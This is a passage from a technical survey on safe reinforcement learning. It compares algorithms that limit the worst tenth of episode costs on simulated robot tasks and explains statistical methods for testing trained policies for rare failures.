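where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants. The first term reacts immediately and disappears once the cost returns to the limit. The third raises the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, these terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

The added terms give the designer more settings to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a standard set of simulated safety tasks, warns that too large a K₃ makes the multiplier oversensitive to noise. This sensitivity matters more for a tail limit than for a mean limit because the CVaR of a few recent episodes is very noisy. A large λ also makes policy updates larger, so Stooke and colleagues' method divides the objective by 1 + λ, as *CSPO* (2026) explains.

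*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the same idea with a more general controller that also estimates disturbances. Giving each state its own multiplier tends to make the oscillations worse. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network that outputs these multipliers can also wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards.

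An adjustable multiplier can also ruin a policy that was doing well. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy's return was −628. The worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of only 6.1, so the policy was safe but no longer useful. With a fixed multiplier, the average return over three runs was 2,656. Tetteh and Fleming chose fixed multipliers after this comparison, though a single run can't establish that they are better in general.

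### Safe on average and unsafe in the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether five standard safe-learning algorithms, which limit the mean cost, also control the worst episodes. They used three navigation tasks like those in the WCSAC experiments, with the same limit of 25 per episode and up to 1,000 steps in each episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate CVaR at α = 10%. In the table, "Lagrangian" means that the algorithm uses an adjustable multiplier.

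| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
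| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, though the highest figure comes from a single training run. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was clearly safe on average but unsafe in the tail, with about 14 of its mean cost of 19 coming from the worst tenth of episodes. The other eight results also had mean costs above the limit, so those algorithms failed even at the easier task of keeping the mean within it.

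Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1:

- A critic predicted which states would lead to a violation, and the agent pursued reward only in the others.
- The state included the remaining budget, and the agent was penalised once it had spent it.
- The multiplier responded to the tail of recent episode costs instead of the mean.
- A critic with 32 quantiles penalised each action by its CVaR.

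None of the 17 measured policies was safe in the tail. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but violations in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. The last two approaches failed in the same way on PointButton1. Giving up on the goal doesn't make a robot safe, because every step it spends in a hazard still counts as a violation. In the worst navigation episodes, violations accumulated over much of the episode.

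### Why the running robots did better

The results were much better for four simulated running robots, which incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines ORAC's optimistic exploration with a quantile critic and a fixed multiplier. Each cell in the table gives the average return, followed by the average cost of the worst tenth. A check mark means every training run kept the worst tenth within the limit of 25.

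| Task | OQ-SAC | Gaussian WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 ✓ | 2,756 / 0 ✓ | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 ✓ | −683 / 4.5 ✓ | 2,909 / 6.1 ✓ | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 ✓ | 551 / 54 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 ✓ | 1,016 / 179.8 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |

On Walker2d, OQ-SAC was within the limit in four of five runs and slightly above it, at 28.3, in the fifth.

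The Gaussian critic worked on HalfCheetah, where WCSAC's return was nearly as high as OQ-SAC's. On Ant, WCSAC was safe in every run, but its return was negative. The negative return may be due to this particular implementation, since Keswani and colleagues reported a return of 2,846 for WCSAC on Ant, with a mean cost of 10.6.

WCSAC's failure on Hopper is also weak evidence against the Gaussian assumption, because its high costs there could come from a weaker penalty rather than a poor model of the tail. WCSAC used a multiplier of 5 on every task, while OQ-SAC used 30 on Hopper.

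OQ-SAC didn't need a tail model on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming removed it. A version that penalised only the mean cost was safe in every run on both, and its return on Hopper was higher, at 1,246. Lowering the limit on the mean cost also worked in single runs. With a training limit of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in the tail on HalfCheetah, with a return of 1,693.

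None of this carried over to four navigation tasks, where OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all exceeded the tail limit. The worst tenth averaged between 76 and 475, and no average return was above 8.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy regularly produces episodes that are both safe and useful. Under OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within the limit, with typical returns of about 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

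Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least 91 episodes must have a cost of 25 or less, so a safe tail always comes with frequent safe episodes. The explanation is useful for its diagnosis that the safe episodes on PointGoal2 were useless, while those on PointButton1 were sometimes good but too rare.

The study doesn't show what makes navigation harder, because every success was in locomotion and every complete failure was in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one run each. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, the return was about zero and the worst tenth was 116, so single runs vary too much for firm conclusions. They also kept the multiplier at 0.06, and a higher one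 might have made the one-hazard policy safe.

Most of the main results rest on three training runs, and each run's tail estimate rests on ten episodes. Each of the 38 runs with stricter approaches tested a different configuration. These runs are enough to show that the failures are common, but not to rank the algorithms precisely.

### When a better tail model can help

A better tail model helps when the agent can already find a safe and useful behaviour but the mean cost doesn't favour it. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, both paths met the mean cost limit of 5, so that limit could not lead the agent to the long path. The danger of the short path was visible only in the tail. The critic also has to be accurate at the chosen α, since underestimating the tail would make the short path look acceptable again.

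If the mean cost is already far above the limit, as in most of the navigation results, estimating the tail more accurately does little to help. The designer should first find out whether any policy produces episodes that are both safe and useful. A simple check is to run policies trained with different multipliers and count these episodes. If there are many, a stricter limit on the mean is worth trying before a more complex critic. If there are only a few, the agent probably needs more exploration or training to produce them more often.

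If there are none, the task may be impossible within the limit, or the methods may be at fault. McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC and ORAC on a modified PointGoal1 with 400 steps per episode and a cost limit of 10. Both kept the average cost of the worst half of episodes below 9, with returns of about 34, compared with 35 for an agent that limited only the mean cost. They trained for five million steps, five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming trained most of their policies.

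The two results are compatible because the worst half is a much easier target than the worst tenth. In McCarthy and colleagues' stricter setting, the worst quarter averaged 10.0 for ORAC, so the worst tenth could have averaged as much as 25, or 2.5 times the limit. Still, useful policies with a moderately safe tail exist on at least one version of this task. The next step for PointGoal1 is therefore to train the existing methods for longer and measure the worst tenth before replacing their model of the tail.

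## Checking a trained policy for rare failures

A fair test of a finished policy needs fresh episodes and a plan that the tester writes before running them. The critic's predictions can't replace this test because the critic learned partly from its own estimates. Nor can the costs logged in training, which came from earlier versions of the policy.

### Fixing the test in advance

The plan specifies the event that counts as a failure, the length of an episode, the level α and the number of episodes, and each choice can change the result. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot and counted an episode as a failure if the robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time. Their failure rate therefore includes slow episodes as well as dangerous ones. Their best policy failed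 in about 1.5 of 10,000 episodes of at most 30 steps each. If the risk per step stayed the same, it would fail in about 0.5% of 1,000-step episodes.

The number of episodes matters because a tester who restarts the count after every failure can eventually get 300 clean episodes in a row from almost any policy. A policy that fails 2% of the time will do this after about 21,000 episodes on average. Testing many policies has a similar effect. If 20 policies that each fail 1% of the time are tested for 300 episodes each, there is a 63% chance that at least one has no failures. The policy that does best in such a comparison needs a second test on new episodes.

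The tester then freezes the policy and runs it with new random seeds. At the start of each episode, the program stores the critic's predicted quantiles and CVaR for the chosen action. At the end, it stores the episode's total cost, both undiscounted and discounted at the critic's rate.

### How many episodes a failure rate needs

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 clean episodes bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Any failures raise the requirement:

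| Failures in the test | Episodes for a bound of 1% | Episodes for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A policy's failure rate has to be well below the bound for it to pass reliably. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) make the same argument in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, but they put the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes at more than 50%, when it is about 14%.

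The episodes also have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 maps give 300 episodes, but if the map determines whether the policy fails, they count as only about 30 independent episodes. The bound is then about 10% instead of 1%.

A CVaR estimate uses even less of the data. The average of the worst tenth of 100 episodes, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, uses only ten of them. Its standard error is about 6 for action A and about 13 for action C. At α = 1%, 1,000 episodes also leave ten costs in the tail, and the standard errors are about 4 for A and 27 for C.

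*BCPPO* used 20 test episodes per policy and α = 5%, so its reported CVaR is just the largest of 20 costs. There is a 36% chance that all 20 fall below the true 95% quantile, in which case the reported CVaR is below the point where the tail starts.

### Confidence bounds for CVaR

A standard error is little help if the sample contains none of the worst costs. An upper confidence bound allows for these missing costs, but it needs an assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) notes that bounds on VaR need no such assumption. VaR doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are.

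The simplest assumption is that no episode can cost more than a known maximum, M. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a bound for this case that was usually tighter than the earlier standard. At 95% confidence, it moves a share 1.22/√n of the probability from the lowest observed costs to M and computes the CVaR of the result. (An erratum, Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrects a formula in the paper that defined CVaR over the wrong tail.)

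With 100 episodes, that share is 12%, which is more than the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR at α = 10% is M. The bound drops below M only after 150 episodes at α = 10%, and only after about 15,000 at α = 1%.

In the speed-limit tasks, an episode can cost at most 1,000. If 1,000 test episodes all cost nothing, the bound on CVaR at 10% is still 387. Lowering it to the usual limit of 25 would take about 240,000 clean episodes. A tester who had defined failure as "any cost at all" could reach the same limit with 1,200 clean episodes. The failure rate is then at most 0.25%, so even if every failure costs 1,000, the worst tenth of episodes averages no more than 25. The general bound is much weaker because it has to hold for every possible pattern of costs.

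If costs have no maximum, theory gives the rate at which the error in a CVaR estimate shrinks with more data, but rarely usable numbers, because the constants depend on properties of the distribution that a tester usually doesn't know. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove that for light tails the chance of a given error in the sample CVaR falls exponentially with the number of samples. For heavy tails, they leave out costs above a growing threshold and require a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. Halving the error then takes four times as much data with p = 2, eight times with p = 1.5, and 64 times with p = 1.2. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that no method can improve on these rates without stronger assumptions.

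Mulumudi and colleagues also give a high-confidence bound for the plain sample CVaR, but it can't be right as stated. Suppose an action costs a million with probability two in a million and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 10% is 20. About one batch of 1,000 episodes in 500 contains the large cost, and the sample CVaR of that batch is 10,000. The bound puts the error below about 2,500 with 99.9% confidence, so it should fail for at most one batch in 1,000, but it fails for about one in 500.

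A truncated estimate could leave out a large cost, so a safety report should also include the raw maximum. Rankings based on sample CVaR need care too. Mulumudi and colleagues show that under heavy tails, a single observation can change which option ranks lowest.

### Comparing predictions with returns

The stored predictions allow a separate test of the critic. The simplest test is to count how often the realised return exceeds a predicted quantile. In 1,000 episodes, about 10 returns should exceed the predicted 99% quantile. If 16 or more do, that is evidence at the 5% level that the predicted quantile is too low.

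Counting how often costs exceed a predicted quantile can miss large errors in CVaR. For action C, a Gaussian critic puts the 99% quantile at 80, but 1.4% of costs exceed it instead of the expected 1%. A test with 1,000 episodes detects this difference only about 30% of the time, even though the critic estimates CVaR at 90 and the true value is 131. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) improves on a single count by testing several quantile levels together.

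Banks face the same problem when they forecast trading losses, and they call CVaR expected shortfall. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study a test that takes the size of each excess into account. With b for the predicted VaR and K for the predicted CVaR, each episode with cost G yields

e = (G − b)₊ / (α(K − b))

If both predictions are right, e averages 1. If K is too low, e averages more than 1, whatever b is. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by 1 − λ + λe, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before the episode. If both predictions are right, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop at any time without invalidating the test.

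For action C's Gaussian critic, with b = 80, K = 90, α = 1% and a stake of 1%, an episode that costs less than 80 multiplies the score by 0.99. An episode that costs 131 has an e of 510 and multiplies the score by about 6.

In simulations by Oestmann and Dickhaus, the forecaster assumed Gaussian shocks when the true shocks followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. They recommend about 2,000 observations to detect the error at α = 1%. At α = 5%, even 3,900 observations gave only a 70% chance of reaching a score of 20, because the two distributions have similar CVaRs at that level. A critic can therefore pass a test at a larger α and still be badly wrong further into the tail.

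With Student-t shocks, the test often failed after 6,000 observations to detect forecasts that were about right on average but ignored changes in risk over time. A critic's errors could go undetected in the same way if it is too pessimistic in safe starting states and too optimistic in dangerous ones. Grouping the episodes by starting conditions before testing would expose these errors, but would leave fewer episodes in each group.

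A high score can also come from a wrong VaR, even if the CVaR is right. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) avoids this problem with a test that needs only the CVaR forecasts. Wang and Yu's test in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) also avoids it, and still lets the tester stop at any time. Their version for independent losses from one distribution suits repeated episodes from the same starting state.

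Comparing a learned return distribution with fresh returns can reveal errors that the training loss doesn't show. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) made this comparison using simulated returns in a small grid world. The agents chose good actions on average, but a critic trained on quantiles learned a badly wrong distribution. The paper advises against this kind of training for risk-aware policies. One small environment isn't enough to justify that advice, but the check is easy to repeat elsewhere.

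### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

The four-legged robot's original policy failed in 3.6 of 10,000 episodes, so random testing finds about one failure every 2,800 episodes. Faster methods steer the simulator towards situations where the policy is more likely to fail.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) addresses the second aim by using reinforcement learning to search for the most probable sequence of disturbances, such as the movements of other traffic, that ends in a failure. Another version of the method searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful when replacing an old policy. Neither version estimates how often failures occur.

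Importance sampling runs more episodes under dangerous conditions and weights the results to correct for this, as CeSoR does in training. Suppose fog occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the tester raises this to one in two. Each foggy episode then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each clear one a weight of about 2. If a test of 1,000 episodes has 500 foggy ones, of which 50 fail, and no clear episode fails, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, random testing would produce about one failure in 10,000 episodes.

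But a single failure in clear weather would have raised the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, twenty times as much as all 50 failures in fog did. Even with no failures in 500 clear-weather episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 0.6%. The low estimate is therefore trustworthy only if the tester has other reasons to believe that clear weather is safe.

Weights can also become extremely large if the test almost never samples some conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) prevents this by drawing a fixed share of episodes from the normal distribution. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), methods that adjust the sampling as they go become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions.

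Uneven weights reduce the information in a sample. After 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm, He and colleagues estimated that their method cut the failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%. The 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval for the new rate was 1.3% to 6.6%. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the learned model that scores how risky each scene is. They used that model to choose the training scenes, to select which of two policies should act during operation, and to choose the test scenes, so a danger that the model scores too low could be missed at all three stages.

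### A learned failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether an agent would fail. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. To find a failure, their method draws 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats.

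To estimate the failure rate, the program accepts each starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weights the results to correct for favouring the riskier ones. Using the square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the outcome also depends on chance events after the start.

The tests used a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure across five agents, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence.

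| | Car, random testing | Car, predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor found failures 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid. The gains for estimating the failure rate were much smaller, at 14 and 34 times, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search only has to find one.

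Random testing was also a poor way to choose between policies. After 500,000 episodes spread over 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 versions had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable. Later versions weren't always safer, so picking the last one would have been a poor rule.

The method depends on the earlier agents failing in ways similar to the final agent. If training removes the old failures and creates a new kind, the predictor may rate the cases that cause them as safe. The search will then rarely try those cases, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester with a real machine can't run that many. They suggest running a random test alongside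 the search, which at most doubles the number of episodes. They tested only starting conditions from the distribution the agent was trained on.

### How a test can mislead

An artificial cost that is meant to be rare may occur often. *BCPPO* added a cost spike whenever the norm of the observation vector exceeded 15, a threshold with no physical meaning. On one navigation task, a standard algorithm had a mean cost of 1.46 per step, and its worst episodes averaged 2.01. If the spikes had been rare, the worst episodes would have averaged many times the mean. The penalties in the EVAC tests had the same weakness.

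More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs, because they show how safe one policy is but not how often the algorithm produces a safe one. If all five training runs produce safe policies, the true share of runs that would produce an unsafe one could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If there are only three runs and all are safe, it could be as high as 63%.

Discounting can make a correct critic look wrong or a dangerous policy look safe. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) notes that practitioners usually judge agents by undiscounted returns, although critics learn discounted ones. Suppose a 1,000-step episode incurs a cost of 1 at each of its last 25 steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the start is about 0.001, but the safety limit applies to the full cost of 25. The tester should therefore compare the critic's predictions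 with discounted returns and use undiscounted costs to check whether the policy is safe.

Conditions may also change after deployment. Suppose a policy completes 3,000 test episodes without failing, and 30 of them are in fog. The overall failure rate is at most about 0.1%, but the rate in fog could be nearly 10%. If a fifth of real episodes are foggy, the policy could fail in about 2% of all episodes, which is 20 times the tested bound.

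Given a limit on how much conditions can change, we can cautiously correct a CVaR estimate, though the limit is difficult to justify. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds CVaR using a distribution known to be close to the true one. For example, if at most 1% of the probability shifts to worse outcomes, CVaR at α = 10% can rise by up to a tenth of the maximum cost, or 100 in the speed-limit tasks.

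### What to report

Readers need the raw counts to judge a safety test. A report should give the definition of failure, α, the discount factor, the episode length, the number of training runs, and the number of test episodes per run. It should show each run separately, including failed and excluded runs, because an average can hide one dangerous policy among several safe ones.

For CVaR, the report should state how many episodes fall in the tail and list their costs. It should separately label episodes that the tester selected for their extreme conditions, as in the hedging experiment, because these may not be the policy's worst. For a weighted test, it should also give the effective number of episodes and the largest weight. Every safety figure should appear with the policy's task success, since some policies meet a cost limit by doing nothing.

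### Events the simulator leaves out

All these methods sample, search or reweight episodes that the simulator can produce. If a driving simulator has no flooded roads, importance sampling can't make them more common, and a learned predictor gets no examples of them in training. A car could complete a billion simulated episodes without a failure and still crash on every flooded road.

With ν for the share of real episodes that contain something the simulator leaves out, the real failure rate is

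(1 − ν) × failure rate in the simulated conditions + ν × failure rate in the missing ones

More simulation reduces uncertainty only about the first failure rate. It provides no information about ν or the failure rate in the missing conditions, so a bound computed from simulation does not bound the real failure rate.

Evidence about events missing from the simulator has to come from other sources, such as accident records, engineering analysis or real trials. Bounding a failure rate takes as many real trials as simulated ones, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 real trials without a failure, under representative conditions. Uesato and colleagues use the example of a car that is allowed at most one crash per 100 million miles. Testing that limit would take about 300 million miles of driving without a crash.
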